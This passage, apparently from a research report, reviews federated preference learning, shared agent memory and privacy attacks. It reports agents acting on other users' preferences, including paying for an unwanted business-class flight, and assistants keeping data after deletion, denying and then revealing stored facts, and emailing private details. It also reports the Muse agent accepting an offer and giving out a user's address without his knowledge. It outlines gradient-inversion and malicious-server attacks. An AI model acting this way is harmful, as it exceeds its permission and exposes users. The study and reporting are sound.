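The improvement from 61.75% to 92.35% overstates what FedGD adds in practice, because the comparison assumes that the server already knows the groups. FedGD needed 200 rounds to find them and another 200 to train. When plain averaging also got 400 rounds, it reached 90.55% after ten local steps, compared with 92.35% for FedGD. After 80 local steps, the two performed equally well. Kim and colleagues conclude that a majority slows training but doesn't prevent it. The distance from the boundary explains why ten local steps were too few after 200 rounds, but not why more rounds with the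 same majority should bring the model back to where ten steps are enough.

Sampling groups equally also gives each member of a five-person group three times the influence of each member of a fifteen-person group. This matters a good deal if some people use the model without adapting it, but little otherwise.

### What the agents gain by sharing

An agent could avoid the conflict by learning only from its own user. Kim and colleagues included this option in their tests with 400 rounds. The simulated clients then took 80 local steps, and the real annotators, described below, took 240.

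| Starting point | Simulated, even groups | Simulated, uneven groups | Real annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 58.05% | 58.70% | 54.59% |
| Plain federated averaging | 94.70% | 93.80% | 63.00% |
| FedGD | 94.30% | 93.75% | 64.41% |
| FedBiscuit | 71.45% | 80.80% | 57.06% |

Simulated clients that shared scored about 36 percentage points higher than those that didn't, even though most of the other clients wanted something different. A client training alone had to learn to recognise humour from a few hundred pairs, whereas the averaged model could already detect it. But the comparison is biased towards sharing, because the average sharing client also took about 1,500 steps training the common model over 400 rounds, while clients without sharing took 80 steps in all. Some of the gap may come from the longer training rather than from other people's data.

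The real annotators were 34 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. Sharing raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points for this group, and FedGD beat plain averaging by 1.4 points, or 24 of 1,700 test choices, in a single run. Accuracy varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 7 to 9 points. With Gemma-2B, a larger model, training each annotator's model alone gave 67.71% accuracy, plain averaging 71.47% and FedGD 72.35%. Sharing added less here, about 4 to 5 points, because a better base model already captures much of what clients would otherwise learn from one another's data.

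These annotators probably didn't want opposite things. The averaged version of Gemma-2B predicted 71.29% of their choices before adaptation and only 0.18 points more after it. They also came from the same project as Wu and colleagues' annotators, who had met to agree on standards. The evidence that one model can serve users who want opposite things therefore comes entirely from simulated clients, whose tastes were consistent and limited to two questions.

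Adaptation also takes data. If each local step uses 16 pairs, as in the training rounds, ten steps draw on up to 160 of a user's choices. A new user hasn't made any choices yet, and when the groups are the same size, the averaged model predicts that user's preferences no better than chance.

### One model for each group

An alternative is to give each group its own model. An agent that knows its user's group can then predict that user's choices accurately from the first day. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, models trained on the true groups predicted 92% of choices without any adaptation.

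*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a simple argument for this approach. Suppose that half of the users get a value of 1 from answer A and 0 from answer B, and the other half the reverse. If everyone gets the same answer, or the same random mix of answers, the average value is 0.5, however good the common model is. If each half gets the answer it prefers, the average is 1.

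People belong to many groups, such as beginners, parents and night-shift workers. A separate model for every combination of ten groups could require 1,024 models, most with hardly any data. Brodkey and colleagues instead keep one mix of answers for each group and combine the mixes of all the groups a user belongs to. Their method needs only one comparison per user. They proved that, with enough users, no fixed mix of answers would win noticeably more comparisons than it loses against the method's choices in any group.

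They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees and measured distortion, which is the value a group would get from its best fixed mix divided by the value it actually gets. With one common mix, the worst-off group had a distortion of 1.28, so its best fixed mix would have given it 28% more. With the group method, the figure was 1.08. However, the groups must be specified to the server in advance, and the server receives each user's memberships and choice, so the method is not yet federated.

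When the server has to discover the groups, separate models can do worse than one. FedBiscuit, which trains a separate selector for each cluster of clients, scored well below plain averaging in the tests above. Its accuracy on the real annotators fell during adaptation, from 59.12% to 57.06%.

That is not a fair trial of FedBiscuit. Wu and colleagues designed its selectors to vote on the training of one model for everybody, not to serve as starting points for individual users. FedBiscuit's equal-sized clusters also cannot fit groups of 15, 15, 5 and 5. Kim and colleagues kept an update rule that weights each returning client by its share of all the data. With 40 clients holding equal amounts of data, one client moves its cluster's model only a fortieth of the way towards its own copy. This slow pace may explain some of the shortfall.

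Kim's dissertation has a cleaner comparison, in which the server knew the true groups from the start and ran ordinary federated averaging within each. The group models performed better before adaptation, but the single averaged model overtook them after a few local steps. Separate models therefore suit users whose agents have little to learn from, if the agents can identify the user's group, while the averaged model suits users with a long record of choices.

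### A hidden type for each user

A third design keeps one collective model but gives it an extra input that describes the user. In *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026), each agent works out this description from its user's choices, so nobody has to define or name groups.

For each pair, the agent takes the model's internal representation of the chosen answer and subtracts that of the rejected one. A small network called an encoder converts these differences into 32 numbers, with a measure of uncertainty for each. A second small network turns the numbers into an adjustment, which the reward model adds to its own score when comparing two answers. The agents train both networks together by federated averaging. Ana's and Tom's agents can use identical networks and still reach opposite conclusions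 because their 32 numbers differ.

The difficulty is that the numbers tend to become the same for everybody. Training penalises descriptions that stray from an expected distribution, and when a user has supplied few choices, the penalty outweighs the benefit of describing that user accurately. Koo and colleagues use two remedies:

- The expected distribution for each agent is a weighted mix of other agents' descriptions. Each agent learns its own weights, so it can draw mainly on users who resemble its own.
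- The server sorts the descriptions into clusters and assigns each cluster a reference point. Training then pulls each description towards its point and keeps the points far apart.

The method was tested on pairs that raters had labelled for either helpfulness or harmlessness. Half of the simulated clients held only helpfulness pairs, and the other half held only harmlessness pairs. GPT-4o compared the resulting model's answers with those of the untrained model. With Gemma-2B and ten clients, the method won 73% of comparisons on helpfulness and 96% on harmlessness, against 52% and 82% for FedBiscuit. With 100 clients, each with less data, it won 60% and 92%, against 43% and 76%.

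Its best result is that it worked almost as well for newcomers. Koo and colleagues left ten clients out of training, then computed each one's description from its own pairs without changing any weights. The newcomers' win rates were 63% and 91%, compared with 65% and 94% for clients that had taken part. A simpler version without the two remedies dropped from 56% to 49% on helpfulness. The newcomers still needed a record of choices, but their agents didn't have to train anything.

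Clients in the minority also did well. With a smaller model, the win rate on harmlessness was 87% when only two of the ten clients were harmlessness clients, compared with 89% when the groups were equal. When only two were helpfulness clients, the win rate on helpfulness was 65%, compared with 66% for equal groups.

The test was favourable. It used exactly two types of client, Koo and colleagues told the server to look for two clusters, and a labelling instruction defined each client's type, rather than a person's taste. The test did not let FedBiscuit adapt to individual clients. Neither study compared the hidden description with an averaged model after local training, so it is unclear which would serve the same user better. The design also requires the server to pass descriptions of users' tastes to other agents.

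### When the average decides

Many people will use the collective model as it comes, because they are new or because a question has never arisen for them before, so it matters to them how the model settles disagreements. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains this using "hidden context", which is anything that influences a choice but isn't in the reward model's input. Who made the choice is hidden context, and so is the fact that Ana was standing on a platform. In effect, Ana in a hurry and Ana at her desk are two different voters.

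Standard training with the Bradley-Terry formula provably ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, a paper from November 2026, still treats this as the known result.

Suppose five users compare three kinds of answer to "Why is my train late?": one line, one line with a reason, and four paragraphs. Three users prefer them in that order. The other two like one line with a reason best, then four paragraphs, then one line. The table shows how often users prefer each row's answer to each column's.

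| | One line | One line with a reason | Four paragraphs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| One line with a reason | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Four paragraphs | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model gives its highest score to one line with a reason, although a majority prefers the plain line to both alternatives. That is arguably a good result, since two people get their first choice and three get their second. But it depends on including the four-paragraph answer in the comparisons, even though that answer is nobody's first choice. Without it, the plain line wins by 60% to 40%. In a network of personal agents, the winning answer therefore depends partly on which answers the agents happen to offer their users.

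People can also gain under this rule by misreporting their preferences. If two of the three people who like the plain line pretend to prefer four paragraphs to one line with a reason, the compromise drops to 50% and the plain line wins with 60%.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any score. When agents take many local steps per round, federated averaging only approximates the proof's result. It also weights users by how many comparisons they provide, unless the operator chooses other weights, so a user who corrects an agent ten times a day has ten times the influence of one who does so once a day.

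A minority can lose under this rule even when the model works as intended. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists "minority erasure" among the failures to expect, where averaging smooths away preferences that are rare but important. Other voting rules would leave different people dissatisfied. Nash learning from human feedback, for instance, looks for an answer, or a random mix of answers, that no other beats on average. In the train example it would pick the plain line, which two of the five users like least. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes making the model's behaviour proportional to the preferences in the population. That may suit a public chatbot, but Tom has no use for a mix, and an agent that followed the proportions would give him the majority's favourite most of the time.

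A collective model can also neglect a minority's strong preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions assistant whose users are mostly from richer families. Most of them prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students with low incomes, so the assistant learns to leave it out. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 point of value when the assistant mentions the grant and 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning it adds an average of 3.2 points per user, but 80% of users still prefer the answer that leaves it out.

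The Borda count uses only an answer's position within each person's range of likes and dislikes. An answer at the top of someone's range counts the same whether it is slightly better than the rest or changes that person's life. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from people's choices between answers, even with an unlimited number of them.

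Choices do carry some information about strength if people are less consistent when they care less. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much value a collective model can lose in that case, and Brodkey and colleagues extended their result to groups. Suppose that each person's values run from 0 to 1 and that choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in value multiplied by a number β. The larger β is, the more reliably people pick what they prefer. With enough data, the best possible guarantee on distortion is

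(β / 2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1)

For β = 1 this is 1.08, so little is lost. For β = 10 it is about 5, so in the worst case the best fixed mix of answers would be about five times as valuable as the one the method learns. Perfectly consistent users are the hardest to serve, because they choose the same way whether they care a little or a lot.

Ignoring the strength of preferences has an advantage, because a rule that counted it fully would give the most influence to the people with the most extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to them could be dangerous.

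They suggest that the reward model should at least show disagreement, by giving each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. On data labelled only for helpfulness or only for harmlessness, the answers themselves accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in scores. When the two kinds of data were mixed without marking which was which, the figure fell to 53%, which revealed that the labels followed conflicting standards. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful answer for 25% of a set of prompts designed to elicit one. Ranking answers by the low end of their range cut this to between 13% and 20%, depending on the version, with little or no loss of accuracy on ordinary requests. Where the range is wide, a personal agent has good reason to ask its user before following the average.

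## What changes when agents share written lessons instead of model weights?

Agents that exchange written notes through a shared memory need no training. A note takes effect as soon as another agent retrieves it, whereas the reward models in the last section took hundreds of rounds to train. Ana's and Tom's agents can exchange notes even if they run on different companies' models, whose weights can't be averaged. Tom can also read a note and delete it if it gives his agent a bad habit.

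Notes also have drawbacks. A note has no effect unless the agent finds it at the right moment, and the agent has to read it again each time, whereas a change to the weights can affect every answer.

In *INMS*, Gao and Zhang (2024) proposed a common pool that all agents write to and read from. According to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), many frameworks for groups of agents still either share all memory, which leaks private information, or give each agent a separate store, which prevents agents from learning from one another.

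Most of what an agent learns mixes lessons that would help other people with preferences specific to its user. Suppose Ana and Tom both write software, and Ana's agent has learned how to add a function to a program: check whether existing code already does the job, write a test, write the function, run the test, and end the function's name in "_y". The first four steps would help Tom, but the "_y" ending is Ana's own rule and would be a mistake in his code.

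### Leaving a blank for the preference

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, built a system called ShareMem that shares the steps and keeps the naming rule private. It works as follows:

1. After a task, a language model compares the record of Ana's session with up to five related notes in her own collection. It can add, rewrite or delete a note, or change nothing. Its instructions are to replace anything specific to Ana with a blank and advice on what to look up, so "end the name in _y" becomes "look up the user's naming rule".
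2. If Ana's collection has changed, the model compares the change with up to five related notes in the shared pool and decides separately whether to edit the pool.
3. When Tom asks for a function, his agent retrieves up to five procedures. His own notes and the pool compete for these places, and notes about the same website or type of service come first.
4. Tom's agent fills in the blanks from a store of his preferences. One search runs automatically and returns up to ten entries, and the agent can search again as it works. The software restricts every search to Tom's store, so his agent cannot reach Ana's preferences even by mistake.

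The note from Ana's timetable question, "give the departure time and stop", would not enter this pool. A suitable replacement would be "check how much detail the user wants".

Editing the notes twice keeps the pool small. On a coding test with three groups of 20 users, ShareMem's pools ended with 40, 17 and 1 notes. When Hu and colleagues allowed the system only to add notes, the pools grew to between 462 and 493 notes and the average score fell from 69.3 to 65.7. Near-duplicates can crowd out other useful notes when there are only five places to fill. The group with a single note had the highest score, so a group can do well with a small pool.

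### How much other people's procedures help

Hu and colleagues tested ShareMem on three benchmarks. Mind2Web measures whether an agent picks the right element and action at each step on recorded web pages. VitaBench 2.0 has food delivery, shopping and travel booking tasks that depend on the user's preferences. MemoryCode checks whether code follows rules the user set in earlier sessions. The table averages the results over four models: Qwen 3.6-27B, DeepSeek v4-flash, Gemma 4-26B and Gemini 3 Flash.

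| What the agent could read | Mind2Web (correct steps) | VitaBench 2.0 (tasks completed) | MemoryCode (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier tasks | 36.0% | 7.1% | 1.9 |
| Its user's preferences | – | 22.0% | 64.6 |
| Its user's preferences and procedures | 43.3% | 22.4% | 67.3 |
| The same, plus others' procedures (ShareMem) | 46.5% | 24.2% | 68.6 |
| The same, plus others' preferences | – | 22.8% | 64.4 |

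Mind2Web contains no user preferences, so agents tested on it had only procedures. Other users' procedures raised their share of correct steps by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points, depending on the model. On VitaBench, other users' procedures added 1.8 points on average, while the user's own preferences added 15 points, most of the improvement over having no memory. On MemoryCode, sharing helped all four models, though DeepSeek gained only 0.16 points.

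The Mind2Web test favoured sharing, because no user's agent had its own notes on the websites in its test tasks. Hu and colleagues then redistributed the same tasks among the users and ran Qwen again. The gain from sharing fell from 4.10 points to 1.30 when about half the test tasks involved a site the user's agent already had notes on, and disappeared when nearly all did. A personal agent would therefore gain most from shared notes on unfamiliar tasks and very little on routine ones, such as its user's weekly shop.

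The notes also came from human demonstrations, which a network of agents would mostly lack. When Hu and colleagues replaced the demonstrations with agents' own attempts, including failed ones, ShareMem's advantage shrank from 4.7 points to 0.3. Keeping only good attempts helped. In a test where agents started with no notes and learned as they went, ShareMem did best, with 39% of steps right, when the minimum score for an attempt to be used was set between 75% and 90% of steps right. Requiring an almost perfect score left fewer attempts to learn from, and the result fell to just under 38%.

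### What happened when agents saw other people's preferences

The last row of the table is for a version that also showed each agent some of other users' preferences. Its average score was lower than ShareMem's with every model on both benchmarks. The largest drop was for Gemma on MemoryCode, from 57.63 to 50.05, which is also below the 56.91 Gemma scored with only its own user's preferences.

The agents had plenty of warning. Every borrowed preference carried a label saying that it belonged to somebody else, and the instructions put the user's own preferences first. Some agents used the borrowed ones anyway:

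- Asked for a function to find a greatest common divisor, DeepSeek named it "fn_gcd_chx". The user's rule was to end names in "_y", and "chx" came from another user's rule.
- Qwen ordered a milk tea hot because another user had once ordered it that way. The user's own record specified extra ice.
- DeepSeek booked and paid for a business-class flight to Seoul for a user who needed economy. Another user preferred business class.

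Hu and colleagues used a language model to look for such cases among the failed tasks in which an agent had seen other people's preferences. It confirmed misuse in about 3.5% of these tasks on each benchmark, and in 10.7% for Gemma on MemoryCode. They did not measure how many cases the model missed.

Besides being misused, borrowed preferences may have lowered performance by displacing the user's own. Each search returned ten preferences, with at least seven places reserved for the user's own, so borrowed ones could displace up to three. When Hu and colleagues removed the reservation, fewer than two of the ten belonged to the user on average, and performance fell further. Tom's agent can thus do worse because it follows Ana's rule or because Ana's rule has displaced one of his.

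Other methods beat ShareMem on some measures. Each model attempted the VitaBench tasks three times. With the other users' preferences added, DeepSeek completed slightly more tasks at least once than it did with ShareMem (42.80% against 42.67%), and Gemma and Gemini completed more tasks in all three attempts (4.41% against 4.02%, and 5.84% against 4.93%). On that last measure, Gemini also did slightly better with no sharing (5.06%) than with ShareMem. With Qwen, an agent that read its user's full history beat ShareMem on VitaBench, and one that saw all its user's coding rules at once beat it by 3.2 points on MemoryCode. Selective retrieval may be the wrong choice when a user's record is short enough to read in full.

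### Procedures that suit only some agents

Procedures do not always transfer either. In *FederatedSkill* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), agents share "skills", folders of instructions and small programs that an agent consults for a type of task. Earlier systems for sharing skills uploaded the full record of each task, including any private data in it. In FederatedSkill, each agent sends only its score on the task and a patch, which is a list of files to add, change or delete in its skill folder. An agent on the server then uses everyone's patches to write a separate update for each client.

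Yang and colleagues tested three clients running on GLM-5, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5, each in a different agent program. Over 20 types of office and data task, sharing lessons raised their success rates from 37% to 43%, 46% to 49% and 39% to 44%. On five of those types, giving each client its own update beat giving them all the same skill by 10 to 12 points. The updates differed because the models did. For instance, Qwen worked better with short numbered steps than with long explanations. Yang and colleagues did not study differences between people's tastes.

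In one case, a procedure transferred well between agents. In a planning task, the first week's backlog and demand together came to 598.24. Working alone, Kimi's agent entered the whole amount as backlog and then added the demand again. Its own notes contained only advice to check the total afterwards. Qwen's agent had met a similar problem and written a formula that subtracts the demand first. The first version of the formula referred to week 4, but two rounds later Qwen's agent changed this to "first period", which made the rule general. Kimi's agent later received the formula and solved the task.

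The same system also gave Kimi's agent a note that made it perform worse. The note, written by GLM's agent, was a table of field names for comparing records from shops, schools and a few other areas. When Kimi's agent had to compare lists of computer servers, it found no matching row and used generic names such as "removed_ids", although the task called for "decommissioned_servers". Qwen's agent, which had not received the table, took the names from the task and succeeded. Even a note that contains no personal preference can be too specific to the situation it came from.

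### Who may read a note, and whom it fits

A different approach is to attach reading rules to each note. Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, designed a system for workplaces where several people use the same specialist agents. Each user has a private store, and there is also a shared one. Every note carries a permanent record of when it was written, who contributed it, which agents helped, and which resources, such as databases, they used. An agent a serving user u at time t can retrieve a shared note m only if

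agents(m) ⊆ agents(u, t) and resources(m) ⊆ resources(a, t)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. Suppose Ana's company has a travel assistant that can search the company's database of negotiated fares, and the assistant writes a note about cheap Monday trains while serving her. Tom can benefit from the note as long as he is allowed to use the travel assistant and the agent serving him can read the database. If he changes jobs and loses access to the assistant, the note stops appearing in his searches, even though nobody has deleted it.

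When five simulated users asked questions about news articles, sharing memories kept accuracy above 90% and cut database searches by up to 61% compared with keeping separate memories. Fewer searches were needed because the users' questions overlapped. In a test where permissions changed over time, users reached only the agents and databases open to them at that moment. Rezazadeh and colleagues caution that the system relies on language models, which can occasionally break the rules. *AIM* (2026) describes a later system that automatically decides whether a note is private and enforces the decision in the search index.

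A note can still be irrelevant to someone who has permission to read it. For example, Tom may be allowed to see Ana's naming rule, but it would be wrong for his code.

Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *Who Remembers What?*, combine the two conditions. In their system, MIXUA, a note may reach only those for whom it is valid and who may also see it. Each note gets one of four audiences:

| Audience | Example of a suitable note |
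|---|---|
| One user with one agent | "Be brief", for an agent that rambles |
| One user with any agent | The user's preferred document format |
| Any user with one agent | A tool that this agent tends to misuse |
| Everybody | A bug in a public software library |

MIXUA first splits the record of each task into reusable and protected material, then gives each part to a separate writer model. The writer that sees protected material can store notes only in the owner's own memory, so the system doesn't rely on the model that writes a note to label it correctly. A language model still makes the split, and a mistake there can give private material to the wrong writer.

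Wang and colleagues tested MIXUA with five invented users and seven agents on programming and spreadsheet tasks. Each user had four preferences for a summary document, covering the file name, date format, sections and a banned type of formatting, and stated them only in the first of three rounds. In later rounds, a single memory store shared by all users and agents raised the share of tasks passed by 11.5 percentage points over no memory, but the agents met only 11% of the document preferences, the same as with no memory. With a separate store for each user and agent, the gain was 4.3 points and the agents met 80% of the preferences. With the versions of MIXUA, the gain was 13 to 16 points and the agents met 80% to 90%.

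The clearest evidence for separating procedures from preferences comes from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues gave agents the wrong user's personal notes but left the shared notes unchanged. The agents passed about as many tasks as before, but met only 21% to 33% of their own user's document preferences.

To measure leakage, Wang and colleagues planted files of invented personal details, such as a half-completed loan application, among the task files. They labeled facts as private based on real answers to a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, so the same kind of fact could be private for one user and not for another. In the three-round test, agents opened a planted file in 11% to 26% of attempts. Three of the four versions of MIXUA put no private facts where they didn't belong in about 18,000 checks each, and the fourth had four violations, or 0.02%. Preferences leaked more often, with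 one user's preference appearing in another user's memory in 0.9% to 4.8% of checks.

These low figures may have missed paraphrased facts, because all the checks looked for exact wording and a language model reviewed only a fifth of them. Each invented fact also had exactly one owner, whereas real people share secrets with a partner or a team. For example, none of MIXUA's four audiences fits a holiday that Ana and Tom are planning together. Deliberate attempts to extract private facts are a harder test.

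Results were less favourable to MIXUA with larger groups. In a single run with 100 invented users, MIXUA scored 5.8 points higher than having no memory, while a single store shared by everybody scored 7.3 points higher. The difference between the two was not statistically significant. MIXUA still met 78% of the preferences users had stated, compared with 11% for the single store. MIXUA is also expensive for a method that needs no training. In the three-round test, the version with the largest gains cost $3.43 per task, including writing the notes, compared with $0.30 without memory.

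### Should agents share preferences at all?

ShareMem gives a good reason to share only the knowledge of which preferences to look up. On MemoryCode with Qwen, procedures raised the score by 1.4 points when the agent could search its user's preferences only once, at the start, and by 9.5 points when it could search again as it worked. Having more turns to work on the task may explain part of the difference, but the result is consistent with procedures being most useful when the agent can look up the preferences they call for.

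A new user's store is empty, however, and searching it again won't help. In the test with 100 invented users, many had no task in the first round and so never stated their preferences. MIXUA met only 45% of preferences across all users, compared with 78% for those who had stated theirs. Knowing what to ask still helps, because the agent can ask the user. It should ask about allergies before a first food order. But few people will answer ten questions to order a cup of tea, and other users' preferences could supply sensible defaults for the questions the agent doesn't ask.

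The swap offers some support for this. Agents with the wrong user's notes met 21% to 33% of the document preferences, compared with about 9% for agents with no notes. The gap probably reflects how often the invented users happened to want the same thing, and real people may agree more or less often. A borrowed preference is also much riskier when the agent is spending money than when it is choosing a date format.

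Hu and colleagues' results do not settle the matter, because their users already had preferences on record and their agents saw other people's preferences one at a time. A summary such as "nineteen of twenty users on this route chose economy" is much better evidence about Tom than one other user's preference for business class, and it identifies nobody. An agent could follow such a summary when nearly everyone agrees and a mistake is easy to undo, and otherwise ask its user. Neither ShareMem nor MIXUA has been tested with such summaries.

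## What can shared material reveal about one person, and what does protection cost?

Federated learning keeps Ana's conversations with her agent, but the numbers the agent sends can still reveal what was in them. In the earlier round with one weight, Ana's agent returned 0.4 and a count of 60 pairs. The 0.4 was the gap between her actual share of short choices and the predicted 50%, so the server can calculate that she chose the short answer in 90% of the pairs, or 54 of 60.

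A full-sized update contains millions of such numbers, and an attacker may be able to use it to rebuild the text that an agent trained on. Someone with access only to the finished model may be able to tell whether it trained on a particular person's data. A profile of someone's preferences can also point to their health or politics. Even without any training, an agent can leak a fact by storing it and repeating it to the wrong person.

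### Rebuilding text from an update

Suppose a reward model looks at three features of an answer: whether it is brief, whether it quotes a price and whether it mentions insulin. The score is a weighted sum of the three. When an agent trains on one pair, the Bradley-Terry formula changes the weights by

step size × (1 − p) × (features of chosen answer − features of rejected answer)

where p is the probability the model gave to the user's actual choice. Say Ana chose a brief answer that mentions insulin over a long one that doesn't, and neither quotes a price. With p = 0.5 and a step size of 1, her agent's update is 0.5 × (1, 0, 1), or (0.5, 0, 0.5). Anyone who reads the third number knows that insulin came up. If both answers had mentioned it, the feature would have cancelled out.

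Similar arithmetic takes place inside language models, although they have no labelled features. A model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector (a long list of numbers). For some layers, the update consists of mixtures of the vectors for the tokens in the training text. If the text has fewer tokens than each vector has entries, these mixtures fill only a small part of the space of possible vectors, and tokens from other texts will rarely fit there. An attacker can therefore try to reconstruct the text from left to right by looking for the token that fits at each position.

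*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a server that follows the protocol and only studies what it receives. An earlier attack, DAGER, accepts or rejects each candidate token and fails once the update contains noise. *TIGER*'s attack instead searches for the vectors closest to the space, which tolerates small errors. On Wikipedia text, it scored more than 70% on a measure of word overlap between the original and the reconstruction, even with added noise of standard deviation up to 0.001. With a type of model that reads the whole text at once, it scored 60% on batches of up to 16 passages.

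That noise was in the style of differential privacy, but a small amount of noise gives only a weak guarantee, so the result doesn't show that a strong guarantee fails. The attack also starts from a gradient, the change to the model computed from one batch of text. An agent that takes many local steps sends the sum of many such changes, which should be harder to separate.

An adapter's small size limits the DAGER attack, which can recover training text from an adapter update only if the text has no more tokens than the adapter's inner width, usually between 1 and 64. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) gets around this limit with a malicious server, which sends out a base model and adapter altered so that each column of the adapter's B matrix picks up the token at one chosen position. With an inner width of 8, the attack could expose up to eight tokens in every layer except the last, or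 up to 88 tokens in a 12-layer model.

Tampering may make the model worse, but Sami and colleagues point out that training usually runs in the background, often at night, when nobody is watching. An agent could refuse any base model that doesn't match a published version, but that would help only if someone independent had examined that version.

### Telling whether someone took part

Taking part in a network can itself be sensitive, for instance if all its members live with depression. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a piece of data tries to find out whether a model trained on it. For a preference pair, the attacker can check how strongly the model favours the chosen answer over the rejected one, because models tend to favour it more strongly in pairs they have trained on.

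*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) tests whether an attack can identify the preference pairs used to train a model. The models were trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) on OpenAssistant, a public collection of rated conversations, and the attack had to separate 1,000 pairs used in training from 1,000 that were not. Training with differential privacy did not protect sufficiently against the attack. Training on artificial preference pairs generated under differential privacy reduced the attack to little better than guessing, probably because the model never trains directly on a real person's pair and so has less opportunity to memorise one.

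Such tests can also exaggerate a leak. If nine in ten people prefer a polite answer to a rude one, anyone can guess Ana's choice with a 90% chance of being right. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) therefore compares the trained model with one not trained on the preference labels. If an attacker guesses 80% of choices correctly with the trained model and 78% with the other, only the extra two percentage points could come from training on the labels.

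A reward model can leak a little information every time an agent uses it. Suppose an agent writes two drafts, which score 1.500 and 1.501, and sends the higher-scoring one. If Ana's data had moved either score by 0.002, the agent might have sent the other draft. One such choice reveals almost nothing, but *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) warns that the leakage adds up over many queries and that the usual method doesn't limit the total. The same concern applies to the design where clients keep their reward models and send out scores.

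### From preferences to health and politics

Ordinary preferences can reveal a trait in combination. Suppose that 100 of a network's 1,000 users have diabetes, and that 60 of them regularly choose low-sugar recipes, along with 90 of the other 900 users. A user who chooses such recipes then has a 40% chance of having diabetes (60 out of 150). Now suppose that half the users with diabetes also ask for meals at fixed times, compared with 5% of the others, and that the two habits are unrelated within each group. About 30 users with diabetes and 4.5 without it would then have both habits, so a user with both has an 87% chance of having diabetes, even if they have never mentioned it to an agent.

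Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel showed in 2013 that a model using only the pages people had liked on Facebook could distinguish Democrats from Republicans in 85% of cases and gay men from straight men in 88%.

An adapter or a numerical description of a user's taste also summarizes many choices, so similar inferences should be possible, though the Facebook study doesn't show how accurate they would be. This is a particular concern for the design by Koo and colleagues, in which the server sends each user's 32-number description to other agents. An adapter that never leaves Tom's device doesn't create this risk.

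### What agents write down and repeat

An agent that can remember a fact and send an email can leak that fact without a special attack. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) audited the memories of five commercial assistants in *FORGETMENOT*: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. In June and July 2026, they opened free accounts for two invented people, each with about 83 personal attributes in 11categories, such as health, finances and family. The values were unusual enough that an assistant was unlikely to guess them.

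The invented people mentioned these facts while asking for help with everyday tasks, and never asked the assistant to remember anything. Jarin and colleagues then deleted the chat history, left the permanent memory on, and checked what information each assistant still retained. In a separate test, they deleted everything, waited 48 hours and checked again.

| Assistant | Attributes stored | Attributes the user could see in the memory list | Direct questions still answered after full deletion |
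|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81% | 40% | 26.7% |
| Replika | 59% | 39% | 13.4% |
| Copilot | 40% | None | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 34% | None | 0.0% |
| Claude | 31% | 25% | 0.6% |

Asking an assistant what it remembers did not reveal everything either. ChatGPT named 31% of the attributes in reply to that general question, but 71% when Jarin and colleagues asked about each one in turn. Copilot denied knowing a birth date, then revealed it when the prompt was reworded. After full deletion, ChatGPT still revealed a bowel disease and drug use. Gemini answered no direct questions by then, but 2.9% of trickier prompts still extracted information.

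People can also store facts by accident. When the invented users pasted in a document or email that happened to contain a word like "remember", the share of attributes that Copilot stored rose from 40% to 65%. The share of identifiers, such as names and phone numbers, that Claude stored rose from none to half.

The audit also tested whether an action could leak memories. Gemini was the only one of the five that would send an email by itself. In tests designed to trigger a leak, 31.9% of its responses gave an outside recipient the attribute being tested, which nobody had mentioned in that conversation. It sent 59 of the 83 attributes at least once, including emergency treatment after a miscarriage and a family's rejection of a son who had come out as gay. It leaked only 10% of identifiers. A filter that looks for phone and passport numbers will miss personal details like the miscarriage, which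 are written as ordinary sentences.

Two invented people are a small sample, and the companies may have changed their systems since July. These assistants kept a separate memory for each user, but in a shared memory, a fact that one agent failed to delete could reach other people's agents.

In a case from September 2026, an agent caused trouble with a fact that its user had deliberately given it. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes how Matt Robb of Toronto let the agent, Muse, sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer his home address and, when the buyer turned up late at night, wrote from his account, "Yep, I'm here!"

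Robb traced the disclosure to an "always allow" permission he had given when he first connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address. He had assumed Muse would still check with him before accepting an offer or giving out the address. With another item, Muse seemingly suggested that he would take $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged that error to the Associated Press.

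An agent can also collect information about people other than its user. Veronica Rivera, a privacy researcher at Georgia Tech, told Grantham-Philips that an agent with access to someone's inbox reads what friends and family have sent, even if they never agreed to it. If Tom's agent learns from his messages, some of what it shares with the network may be about Ana.

### Hiding each update in a sum

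Secure aggregation prevents the server from doing what it did to Ana at the start of this section. Each pair of agents agrees on a secret random number, which one agent adds to its contribution and the other subtracts from its own. The random numbers cancel when the server adds up the contributions.

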